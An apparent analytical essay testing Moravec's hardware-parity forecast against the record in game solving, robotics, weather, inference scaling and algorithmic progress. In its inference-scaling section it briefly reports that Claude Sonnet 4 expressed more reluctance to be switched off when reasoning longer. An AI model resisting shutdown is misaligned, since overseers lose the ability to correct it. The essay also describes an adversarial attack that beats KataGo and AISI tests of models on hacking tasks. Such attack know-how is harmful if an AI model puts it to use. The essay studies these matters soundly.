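Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 and spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the following decade on computers for automated reasoning. The project measured their speed in logical inferences per second. One inference is a step such as concluding that a robin has feathers from the facts that all birds have feathers and a robin is a bird. The engineers built working parallel machines, but the machines never produced the conversational and expert systems the project's founders had hoped for.

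Duch had cited this project to Moravec in 1998 as evidence that speed alone was not enough. A program can infer only what follows from facts people have already entered. If nobody has entered the fact that a glass of water spills when it tips over, a million times more inferences won't supply it. More inferences may even make the process harder to manage, because the number of possible chains of inference grows exponentially, like the number of lines of play in Go.

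The project was a poor test of Moravec's own claim, however. Its most ambitious target was a billion inferences per second. Even at 1,000 instructions per inference, that is a million MIPS, a hundredth of his estimate for the brain, so he could argue that the machines lacked speed as well as knowledge.

Later events support part of each man's view. Language models acquired a great deal of common sense from text, which required both far more computation than anyone had in the 1980s and a method that learns. On modern chips, the Fifth Generation's programs would only have reached the same conclusions faster.

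### The limit on weather prediction

In 1961 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, restarted a simple computer simulation of the weather from the middle of an earlier run. He typed in 0.506 where the machine had stored 0.506127. The new run followed the old one for a while and then diverged until the two had nothing in common. In a chaotic system like this, small errors grow roughly exponentially. If an error starts at *e*₀ and doubles every *τ* days, it reaches a size *E* after

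*T* = *τ* × log₂(*E* / *e*₀) days.

Suppose a forecast starts with an error of half a degree, the error doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches eight degrees. The forecast then lasts eight days. Halving the initial error adds two days, and halving it again adds two more. A twenty-day forecast needs an initial error 64 times smaller than the original half degree.

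A faster computer can reduce the errors that come from coarse grids and crude physics, but the initial error also depends on measurements of the atmosphere. Thompson and colleagues list sources that include more than 10,000 staffed and automatic ground stations, 1,000 upper-air stations, and thousands of ships and aircraft. These still leave large gaps over the oceans, and more processors cannot supply the missing measurements.

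In 1969 Lorenz argued that forecasts are more limited than the formula implies. Errors in small features such as individual clouds grow much faster than errors in large storms, so each improvement in detail extends the forecast by less than the last. If one halving added two days, the next one day and the next half a day, an endless series of halvings would add only four days. Meteorologists commonly put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that forecasts outside the tropics could gain up to five days if the initial error fell to a tenth of its current size, but that further reductions would add little.

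A 2025 experiment raised doubts about the exact two-week figure. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim of the University of Washington searched for the starting conditions that would have given GraphCast, DeepMind's learned weather model, its best predictions of the weather in 2020. With those conditions, the error in its ten-day forecasts fell by 86 percent, and its forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days. But they chose the conditions using knowledge of the later weather, which no forecaster has. The same conditions improved a different learned model by at most 21 percent, so some of the adjustment probably compensated for GraphCast's own faults. Tiny errors also tend to grow more slowly in learned models than in the real atmosphere. The result makes me less sure that the limit is two weeks, but I don't take it as evidence that there is no limit.

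Forecasters also use extra computation to run a model many times from slightly different starting points and see how far the results spread. According to Thompson and colleagues, this can multiply the computing needed by 50 to 100. Forecasters can then give a probability, such as a 70 percent chance of rain next Thursday. This tells the public how uncertain the forecast is, but it doesn't let forecasters predict much further ahead.

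### Games with a perfect answer

Checkers programs reached a point where they could not improve further. Bouzy and Cazenave report the match results of Chinook, a program that Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues developed at the University of Alberta.

| Year | Opponent | Won | Lost | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Marion Tinsley | 2 | 4 | 33 |
| 1994 | Don Lafferty | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| 1995 | Don Lafferty | 1 | 0 | 31 |

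The share of draws rose from 85 to 97 percent, as one would expect if both sides played almost perfectly. In 2007 Schaeffer's team announced a proof that checkers is a draw when neither player makes a mistake. Dozens of computers had worked on the proof, with interruptions, since 1989. A program that follows it cannot lose from the normal starting position, so a computer a million times as fast could at best draw against it.

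A game can be solved even when it has an enormous number of positions. Go-moku allows about 10¹⁰⁰ positions, but in the 1990s Victor Allis and colleagues found a winning strategy for the first player. They could do this because a player can win by making a series of threats that the opponent has to answer, which leaves very few replies to check.

A ceiling of this kind would undermine the hardware-parity forecast only if it lay below what people can do. In both games it lies above the best human play, though Tinsley, who lost only a handful of games in forty years, was already very close to it.

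### Beating a superhuman Go program

The Go programs that followed AlphaGo had a weakness that ordinary matches had not revealed. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest program available to the public. They trained an opponent, or adversary, solely to beat KataGo. During training, the adversary could test KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's internal settings. Training the adversary took less than 14 percent of the computation that had gone into KataGo.

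The adversary's most successful strategy is to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe, and then capture the whole ring. The adversary loses to amateurs, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that it exploits a specific flaw in KataGo. A program that had learned to play better Go than KataGo would beat amateurs too.

Extra search helped KataGo surprisingly little:

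- With no search, it lost all 1,048 games.
- Examining 4,096 positions before each move, already enough to play far better than any person, it lost 95.7 percent.
- Examining 10 million positions before each move, it lost 72 percent.

Between the last two settings, search increased about 2,400-fold and KataGo's share of wins rose from 4 to 28 percent. That is a gain of about 375 Elo points, or 110 for each tenfold increase in search, less than half the historical average for Go. If the trend continued, KataGo would need another thirtyfold increase, to about 300 million positions a move, to win half its games. This is a crude extrapolation from two points, and the version with less search had also been slightly modified to resist an earlier attack. Still, the results suggest that extra search reduces the weakness, but that it takes very large increases to do so.

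Training KataGo against the ring attack did not remove its vulnerability to adversaries either. Since December 2022 its developers have started a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions that show the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the resulting networks against new adversaries. One adversary beat the strongest network from the end of 2023 in 91 percent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions a move, using a different attack in which KataGo repeatedly gives away two stones. At high levels of search this attack was less effective than the ring attack, so the training may have helped somewhat.

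Human experts can learn these strategies and use them without a computer's help. KataGo's rating therefore predicts its results well against ordinary opponents but poorly against someone looking for a flaw. Tests of whether a machine has reached human level mostly measure average performance, as Elo ratings do. In a job such as guarding a bank's accounts, where opponents choose the situation, a machine could match people on average and still perform far worse than them in the cases that matter.

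### Moravec's robots

Moravec's forecasts did worst in robotics, his own field. He had forecast reptile-like robots in 1991, and in 1998 he told Duch that robots had not yet reached the level of a lizard but would by 2010. His 1999 article described these robots as human-sized machines with 5,000-MIPS computers that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages, take out the rubbish and run programs for almost any other simple chore. Scientific American's website still carried the forecast in 2008, with the same date.

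By then Moravec had already changed the date in *Robots*, a set of slides that seem to date from the early 2000s. He forecast froglike household robots for 2015 and lizardlike "universal" robots for 2020. He had also raised the computing requirement from 5,000 MIPS to tens of thousands.

Moravec's predictions and plans for simpler machines were more successful. In the slides, he predicted that by 2010 a small robot vacuum cleaner would map a home, plan its own routes and recharge itself, and Neato started selling one that year. In 1999 he had planned a camera-equipped "navigation head" for factory vehicles, and Seegrid, a company he co-founded in 2003, later sold self-driving industrial trucks that navigate with cameras. But no company sold a universal robot in 2010 or in 2020.

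The computers Moravec forecast arrived on time. A home computer in 2009 ran at 10,000 MIPS, already twice his 1999 estimate for a lizard. The RTX 5090 graphics card runs at about 20,000 times the lizard estimate, if a floating-point operation counts as one instruction. Robots still lack a small animal's general competence, and slow processors could explain this only if his estimate were more than 20,000 times too low. The card uses over 500 watts, which would quickly drain a small robot's battery, but a robot can use a computer elsewhere by radio, as Moravec's own robot did.

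Moravec said in 1999 that it would count against his assumption if robots still lacked a skill once their computers matched the whole brain. Handling unfamiliar objects looks like such a skill for now. But he was thinking of a fundamental ability that brains have and computers lack, and there are more ordinary explanations for why robots lack this skill.

In 1988 Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make a computer perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is now known as *Moravec's paradox*. He explained it by evolution, which has had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving, and perhaps a hundred thousand to refine abstract thought. We find the older skills effortless, so we underestimate how hard they are. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that the paradox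 mostly reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and that it doesn't predict which will prove easy. Computer vision supports his objection, since machines now recognise objects well even though sight is one of the oldest skills.

Another explanation is the lack of data. Language models learned from text that already existed. No comparable record existed of what a hand feels and does while folding a shirt, so companies have to create one, usually by having people guide robots through each task. Faster chips do not speed up that work. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. In November 2025 the company Generalist AI reported that it had collected 270,000 hours (about 31 years) of robot handling data, probably one of the largest collections at the time. An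 hour of reading is not equivalent to an hour of handling, but the gap is still enormous.

Simulation avoids the problem for some skills. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues used a single graphics card to simulate thousands of four-legged robots at once, and trained a controller for walking on flat ground in under four minutes. The controller then worked on a real robot. In his flood metaphor, Moravec put locomotion among the last human skills that machines would match, and here more computing power improved performance as he predicted. It has helped less with manual skills, because friction, soft materials and the feel of an object are much harder to simulate accurately than a foot striking the floor.

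There is some evidence that robots improve predictably with more training data. In a study presented in 2025, Fanqi Lin, Yingdong Hu and colleagues collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and found that a robot's performance in new places followed a rough power law in the number of environments and objects it had trained on. Repeating a task many more times in the same place added little. The robot company Physical Intelligence reported a similar result in April 2025. Using its model π0.5, a wheeled robot with two arms tidied kitchens and bedrooms it had never seen, though it still made mistakes. The training data included about 400 hours of such work in roughly 100 homes and a much larger amount of other data. Generalist AI says its larger models also follow a power law, while its smallest ones stopped improving as the data grew, but these are the company's claims about its own product.

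Brooks doubts that training robots mainly on video will produce dexterous hands. In a September 2025 essay, he pointed out that this training leaves out touch, while a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors of the most sensitive kind. If he is right, more of the same data will bring only limited gains, and dexterous hands will first require better touch sensors.

Companies' plans suggest that general-purpose robots are at an early stage. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household robot, and said that a remote human operator could guide it through chores it had not learned. In January 2026, Hyundai, which owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics, announced that its humanoid Atlas would start sorting parts at a car factory in Georgia in 2028 and assembling components by 2030. Nobody seems to have shown a robot that does most simple chores in an ordinary home for months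 without help. Moravec thought industrial customers would accept no less than six months without trouble.

### Which limits a new method can remove

For a long time, faster hardware helped little with Go, until programmers changed the method. A change of method also ended programs' dependence on facts that people typed in by hand. Programmers can often also replace an algorithm that divides badly among processors with one that divides well, but not if the problem itself requires each step to use the result of the one before.

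No method can beat perfect play at checkers or predict the weather from measurements that nobody made. Better methods can only bring forecasts closer to the limit set by chaos, wherever it lies. These permanent limits also apply to people, so they are no argument against Moravec. A machine does not need to forecast the weather a month ahead to reach human level, because no human brain can do it.

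Obstacles that can be removed weaken Moravec's forecast more than permanent ones do. The first program that could beat a beginner at Go appeared in 1968, 38 years before Monte Carlo tree search, and nothing in the hardware trend indicated when that method would come. Dexterous handling and resistance to deliberate attack may now be where Go was before it. People can do both, so some method exists, and data collection or better training may be enough. Moravec's curve predicts when a robot will have a fast enough computer, but not how long matching performance will take after that. For a robot to match a lizard, the computer was fast enough by about 2009, and the wait for the performance has already lasted 17 years.

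## Spending more compute on each answer

A robot with a fast enough computer still needs somebody to find a method and collect the data, but a finished language model can use extra computing power without further training by doing more work on each question. It can write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. It can attempt the question many times and use a vote or a checking program to pick one attempt. Or it can work for hours with tools, running code, reading the results and correcting its mistakes. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) treats all of these as ways to spend a single budget of inference compute. A chess program also uses inference compute when it searches deeper. Moravec's hardware parity refers to computing speed, but a machine can also do ten times the work by running ten times as long.

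### Many attempts at one problem

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) describes repeated independent attempts as the most common of these methods. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* at 1 percent and 100 attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63. On a set of problems that are all this hard for the model, 63 percent would have a correct answer among the attempts.

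Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured this share, which they call coverage, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02 percent of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1 percent with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems reported in open-source software, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9 percent with one attempt and 56 percent with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43 percent with one attempt.

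These gains are large, but much smaller than the formula gives for problems of equal difficulty. If the DeepSeek model had a 15.9 percent chance on every problem, 20 attempts would have solved 97 percent of them. After 250 attempts it had still not solved 44 percent, so its chance on most of those must have been far lower, and on some it may have been zero. Brown and colleagues found that coverage *c* usually follows a curve of the form

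*c* ≈ exp(*a* × *k*^*b*),

where *a* and *b* are negative numbers that depend on the model and the task. A curve of this kind through the two DeepSeek results gives about 70 percent for 2,500 attempts, so the next tenfold increase would add 14 points. And extra attempts are useless if the model can never find the answer. None of the eight models in an older family, Pythia, solved any of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

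Several attempts with a cheap model can still solve more problems for less money than one attempt with an expensive model. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 percent for $10.80 in total. A single attempt per problem solved 24 percent with GPT-4o for $39, and 26.7 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for $51.

### Weak checkers

Coverage helps only users who can tell which attempt is right. Brown and colleagues checked software with the tests that came with the benchmark. A programmer fixing a new bug usually has no such tests and has to write some, which may miss errors.

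Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 5 percent of wrong ones, and the model is right 1 percent of the time. In 1,000 attempts, about 10 right answers and 50 wrong ones will pass. The first accepted answer is right with probability

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.168,

or about 17 percent, however many attempts the model makes.

| Attempts allowed | A right answer is among them | The first accepted answer is right | The first accepted answer is wrong |
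|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 17% | 83% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 17% | 83% |

In the first few rows, the last two columns add up to less than 100 percent because the checker sometimes accepts nothing. More attempts help at first by making it more likely that the checker accepts an answer. By 100 attempts, nearly every problem has an accepted answer, and further attempts stop helping. For that answer to be right 90 percent of the time, the checker would have to accept only about one in 900 wrong answers. A better model would also help, since one that is right 20 percent of the time would reach 83 percent with the original checker.

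In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) attribute some of the enthusiasm for repeated attempts to the finding that coverage keeps rising predictably, which suggests that a model could keep trying until it succeeds. But in coding and reasoning, the usual checkers are unit tests or another language model as a judge, and both accept some wrong solutions.

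Without an automatic checker, finding a correct answer can be much easier than recognising it. Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, 128 problems from a mathematics benchmark called MATH. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9 percent with 100 attempts to 98.4 percent with 10,000. They then selected a final answer by majority vote or with a learned score, and the largest improvement in the share answered correctly over the same range was from 40.5 to 41.4 percent. With 10,000 attempts, these methods therefore missed an available correct answer on more than half the problems.

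Voting fails because it only identifies the model's most common answer. If the right answer turns up in 30 percent of attempts and a particular wrong one in 40 percent, extra attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win.

### Choosing by a learned score

When a learned score is used to choose among answers, quality can level off or even fall as the number of candidates grows. Developers train a *reward model*, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and use it to pick the best of *n* candidates. Its score is only an imperfect measure of quality. The best-scoring of ten candidates is probably good, but ten thousand may well include a few bad answers that the model scores too highly, and one of those gets picked.

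Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this with two reward models. They let one, the "gold standard", define true quality in place of human judges, and trained the other to imitate it. When they selected more and more strongly by the imitation's score, true quality rose, peaked and then fell, which they call overoptimisation. For the best of *n* candidates they fitted

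gain in true quality = *d* × (*α* − *β* × *d*), where *d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*).

Here *d* measures how far the selection departs from the model's usual answers, *α* is the initial benefit of selecting, and *β* is how quickly the score's errors reduce that benefit. With made-up values of 1 for *α* and 0.25 for *β*, the gain is 0.83 for 10 candidates, 1.00 for 100, 0.95 for 1,000 and 0.81 for 10,000. Generating 10,000 candidates therefore takes a thousand times as much computation as generating 10 and gives a slightly worse answer.

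A larger reward model changes *α* and *β* predictably, so developers can estimate where the peak will be. Gao and colleagues found about the same amount of overoptimisation when a larger model wrote the candidates. Training the reward model on more comparisons between answers raises the peak, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) fits the peak gain to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, from 600 to 300,000. On that curve, another 500-fold increase would add about three quarters as much gain as the increase from 600 to 300,000 did.

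### Longer reasoning

The simplest way to use more compute on a single attempt is to reason for longer, and this accounts for much of the recent progress in mathematics and science. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the earlier model he assumes Anthropic built it from. The reasoning model scored 34 points higher on difficult MATH problems. About 6 points came from better answers at the same length, and the other 28, or 82 percent of the gain, came from reasoning up to 30 times as long. Longer output accounted for 63 percent of the gain on a set of science questions and 92 percent on a mock mathematics contest. Researchers at Epoch AI had put the share at about half, but they noted that their estimate was uncertain because the new model wrote longer answers even with its reasoning switched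 off.

The gains do not continue forever. *s1* (2025) reports that every method it tested for lengthening a model's reasoning eventually levelled off or ran into a limit, such as the amount of text the model can handle at once.

Sometimes longer reasoning makes the answer worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to produce this effect and tried them on nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. In the simplest task, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, then reads some irrelevant statistics or computer code, and then has to say how many fruits it has, which is always two.

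| Task | Model | Little or no reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, with irrelevant figures | Claude Opus 4 | nearly 100% right | 85 to 90% |
| Counting, with five irrelevant figures | DeepSeek R1 | 70% right | 30% |
| Counting, with irrelevant code | Claude Opus 4 | nearly 100% right | about 80% |
| Accepting being switched off | Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% of answers | 47% |
| Accepting being switched off | OpenAI o3 | 72% of answers | 76% |

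In their written reasoning, the models often reached the simple answer, then went back and tried to use the irrelevant details. OpenAI's o3 mostly resisted them, but it did badly when the question resembled a famous puzzle. For example, when asked for the number of rooms in a problem worded like the birthday paradox, it tended to apply the paradox's solution instead of answering "one".

Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Claude Opus 4 at first relied mostly on hours of study, the best predictor, but with more reasoning it shifted towards weaker predictors, sleep and stress. Giving the models 8 or 16 examples with the correct grades largely removed the problem.

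Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. First, they asked the model for more or less reasoning. Second, they had it answer each question five times without specifying a length, and compared the short attempts with the long ones. On logic puzzles, long attempts were clearly less accurate in the second setting, but asking for more reasoning had mixed effects. A model may reason for longer because it has already made a mistake, so in the second setting the failure could have caused the extra length. The same could be true of the drop for DeepSeek R1 in the table. The drops for Claude Opus 4 are better evidence that extra reasoning was the cause, because they also appeared when the researchers set the length.

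The effect is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. Gema and colleagues found high accuracy at every reasoning length on four standard sets of arithmetic problems, including one with irrelevant information. Tasks on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones showed little decline with longer reasoning. Most of the safety questions also gave flat or noisy results, although Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more reluctance to be switched off when it reasoned for longer. All nine models are now more than a year old, and their successors may behave differently. But the study shows that developers cannot assume more reasoning is harmless, particularly when a question includes a lot of irrelevant material.

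### Long runs with tools

A model that runs code can check whether the code works, whereas reasoning alone can lead a model into an error. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how much further such models get when it lets them use more tokens.

In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at a hacking task. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8 percent of the tasks went unsolved until AISI raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Older models gained less from the larger budgets. A run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

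AISI also tested seven models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau. But better models made a bigger difference than more tokens. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8.

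AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, reports that with 2.5 million tokens, the best models could complete 80 percent of hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they could complete the same share of tasks that take about 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is presumably rough, because AISI had explained in May that without the 2.5-million-token limit, success rates were too high to calculate such a figure from its tasks.

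The gains extend to some tasks beyond hacking. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on two software benchmarks by about 25 percent. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks more compute helps most where a model can check its own work, by running a program or trying an attack, and little where feedback is weak or absent. This fits the results on repeated attempts, which levelled off in mathematics when the answer was chosen by vote but not in software when tests could check it. AISI cautions that the gains may not continue for all software work, citing findings by METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete.

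### Unsolved problems in mathematics

Mathematics has a nearly perfect checker in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 open problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them as the most difficult and interesting of more than 600, and a model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean.

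Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and changes to its set-up, and reports that Astra solved five of the problems at least once.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
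| No. 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| No. 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| No. 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| No. 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| No. 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

A few problems were easy for Astra, a few depended on luck, and most were never solved, which is the pattern behind the coverage curves. If the 56 unsolved problems were all equally hard, 172 failures on them would mean that the chance of solving one was probably no more than about 2 percent per attempt. At 1 percent, 100 attempts at each would solve 63 percent of them, but at $300 an attempt that would cost $30,000 a problem.

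Epoch AI puts the cost of the benchmark run at roughly $20,000 and the cost of all the attempts at over $220,000, so the first two solutions cost $10,000 each and the next three about $67,000 each. But according to a footnote in the accompanying paper, Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software used those of an older model, and attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to between $545 and $572. The paper therefore does not count a solution to problem 1 that cost $405. With that solution included and the 65 failures counted at the true prices, the run must have cost about $37,000 and found three solutions. On either count, the later solutions cost about seven times as much each. This is only a rough measure of the returns, because some of the money was spent on solving the same problems again.

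Lean is reliable, but writing proofs in it can be expensive. A model may find a proof, but the budget may run out before the model can write it in Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures earlier in 2026, the written proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions were among over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. So AI could solve at least some of the problems that Astra had failed to solve, but Epoch AI's list does not show how much of the improvement came from a better model and how much from a larger budget.

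### Whether the cost lasts

A developer pays for training once, but inference costs money every time the model is used. Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that this changes the economics of AI. If an ability takes 30 times as many tokens, it costs 30 times as much on every use, and more customers don't reduce the cost of each answer.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord tried to quantify this using a chart from METR. He divided the cost of a software task by the time a human engineer would need for it, then compared the resulting hourly rate with the engineer's $120. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. The total therefore rose about 25-fold, from about $10 to $240, for a task less than three times as long. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at the limit of its ability, where it failed half the time. The chart covered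 only a few models, and Ord suspects that it overstated OpenAI's prices.

Epoch AI replied that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to answer 27 percent of the questions on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens to reach the same score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold a year. Overall, Epoch AI estimates that costs fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it costs $500 two years later.

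*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) lends some support to both sides. It found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen very fast, but also that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models. The two claims are compatible, because Ord is mainly describing what the newest abilities cost when they first appear, and Epoch AI what they cost a year or two later.

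They disagree more about what rising costs mean. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, points out that a person also costs more for a longer job. If a model uses ten times the tokens on a task ten times as long, its cost relative to a human's stays the same. Ord's worry applies only when the cost grows as a share of what a human would charge. Redwood Research suspects that most of the progress in 2025 did not depend on that kind of growth, but it illustrated the argument with invented data.

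AISI's results suggest that both things are happening. At the frontier, models given 20 times as many tokens could do tasks 7 times as long, so the token limit per hour of human work nearly tripled. AISI also reports that the tokens a task needs grow as a power of the human time, with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0. That would mean tokens per hour of human work stay constant or fall as tasks get longer. But its examples, thousands of tokens for a minute's work and millions for an hour's, rise too steeply for that. AISI may have instead fitted human time as a power of tokens, in which case tokens per hour of human work are rising.

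The cost is rising from a low level, though. Fourteen hours of work by Ord's human engineer would cost $1,680, while every run of up to 50 million tokens in AISI's March tests cost less than $60. Newer models may cost more per token, but their prices would have to be many times higher before the human became cheaper.

Ord has since said in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord* that he expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. He added that benchmarks that ignore cost might not show much of the problem.

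For Moravec's forecast, high inference costs mean a delay between the first machine that can do a job and the first one worth buying. If the first machine costs 100 times too much to run, and that cost falls five- to tenfold a year, the rate Epoch AI gives, the delay is two to three years. If the savings came only from hardware, which AI Impacts found gets ten times cheaper every 10 to 16 years, the delay would be 20 to 32 years. Most of the fall in cost would therefore have to come from better models and software. Epoch AI warns that these savings could slow down, because models below a certain size probably cannot do such work, however well developers train them.

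## Better algorithms and forecasts based on training compute

Researchers measure improvement in software by choosing a fixed level of performance, such as a chess rating or a share of images classified correctly, and comparing how much compute older and newer methods need to reach it. They call the fall in that amount over time *algorithmic progress*. If a method from 2020 needs 10²⁰ FLOP and one from 2022 needs 10¹⁹, algorithms became ten times as efficient in two years, a factor of about 3.2 per year.

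A developer's *effective compute* is its physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. A developer with five times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient has 15 times the effective compute.

### A modern chess program on a 1994 processor

Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern chess program on a 1994 home computer plays at the level of a 1997 supercomputer. The estimate comes from Michael Hippke's *Measuring Hardware Overhang* (2020). Hippke reduced the computing power available to Stockfish 8, a leading program, and estimated that it would fall to Kasparov's level on a 100-megahertz Intel 486, a computer on sale three years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

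A 486 executes at most about one instruction per clock cycle, so this one ran at no more than 100 MIPS. Moravec had credited Deep Blue with 30,000 times as much, 3 million MIPS, and his chess comparison implied that the brain had at least that much computing power. With a program as efficient as Stockfish, that minimum drops to 100 MIPS, so the match puts almost no limit on the brain's computing power.

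Comparing Stockfish with Deep Blue overstates software progress, because Deep Blue depended so heavily on its special chips. In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2021 essay, Christiano used Hippke's data to make a fairer comparison with Fritz, which won the computer world championship in 1995. By this measure, hardware improved much more than software. Modern software would have cut the compute needed to win that championship by a factor of about 50, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of the compute by a factor of far more than 1,000.

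Christiano then looked instead at how to reach the playing strength of 2015. Better software mattered far more in this test, because programmers "basically just can't scale old algorithms up to modern performance". Whether hardware or software contributed more over the same twenty years of chess therefore depends on which year's performance is held fixed.

### From image classifiers to language models

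Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI made the best-known measurement of algorithmic progress in neural networks in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Their baseline was AlexNet, whose victory in a 2012 image-classification contest helped start the deep-learning boom. They trained later networks only until each matched AlexNet's accuracy, and counted the operations this took. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet. Across all their networks, the compute needed halved about every 16 months. Computing power that doubled every two years would have grown about 11-fold over the same seven years.

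In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues applied the idea to over 200 results from language models published between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the training compute needed to predict standard texts equally well halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Other estimates of the rate of progress in language models are far higher.

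| What is held fixed | Time for the compute needed to halve | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in sorting images, 2012 to 2019 | 16 months | 1.7 times |
| Error in predicting text, 2012 to 2023 | 8 months | about 3 times |
| Score on a broad set of benchmarks, recent language models | as little as 2 months | up to about 60 times |

Over five years, a threefold yearly improvement cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 240, while a 60-fold yearly improvement cuts it by a factor of nearly 800 million.

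Most of the disagreement comes from what each estimate measures. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which depends on the first stage of training. The highest estimates come from comparing the benchmark scores of finished models, which also rise with reinforcement learning, better-chosen data and longer reasoning before each answer. Some models learn from the answers of larger ones, but the compute used for the larger model is not included in the smaller model's total. Developers can also train models for the benchmarks, which raises scores more than general ability.

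The higher figures also mainly describe catching up with abilities that existing models already have. Once a company has shown that a model can do something, others often find a much cheaper way to do it, sometimes by using the first model. This helps anyone who wants to buy the ability, but the figures are a poor guide to how much compute the next new ability will take.

Scott Alexander (2026) reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that measured progress can also vary tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Researchers have already found most of the savings on easy tasks, which by 2019 included matching AlexNet, but hard tasks still leave a lot of room for improvement.

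### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the gains in language models to particular inventions in a second 2025 paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, a gain of about 2.5-fold each year. They removed individual improvements from small models and measured how much more compute the models needed to do equally well. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated from other papers that those they had not tested added less than another tenfold. Multiplied together, these gains come to less than 100-fold, which leaves a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

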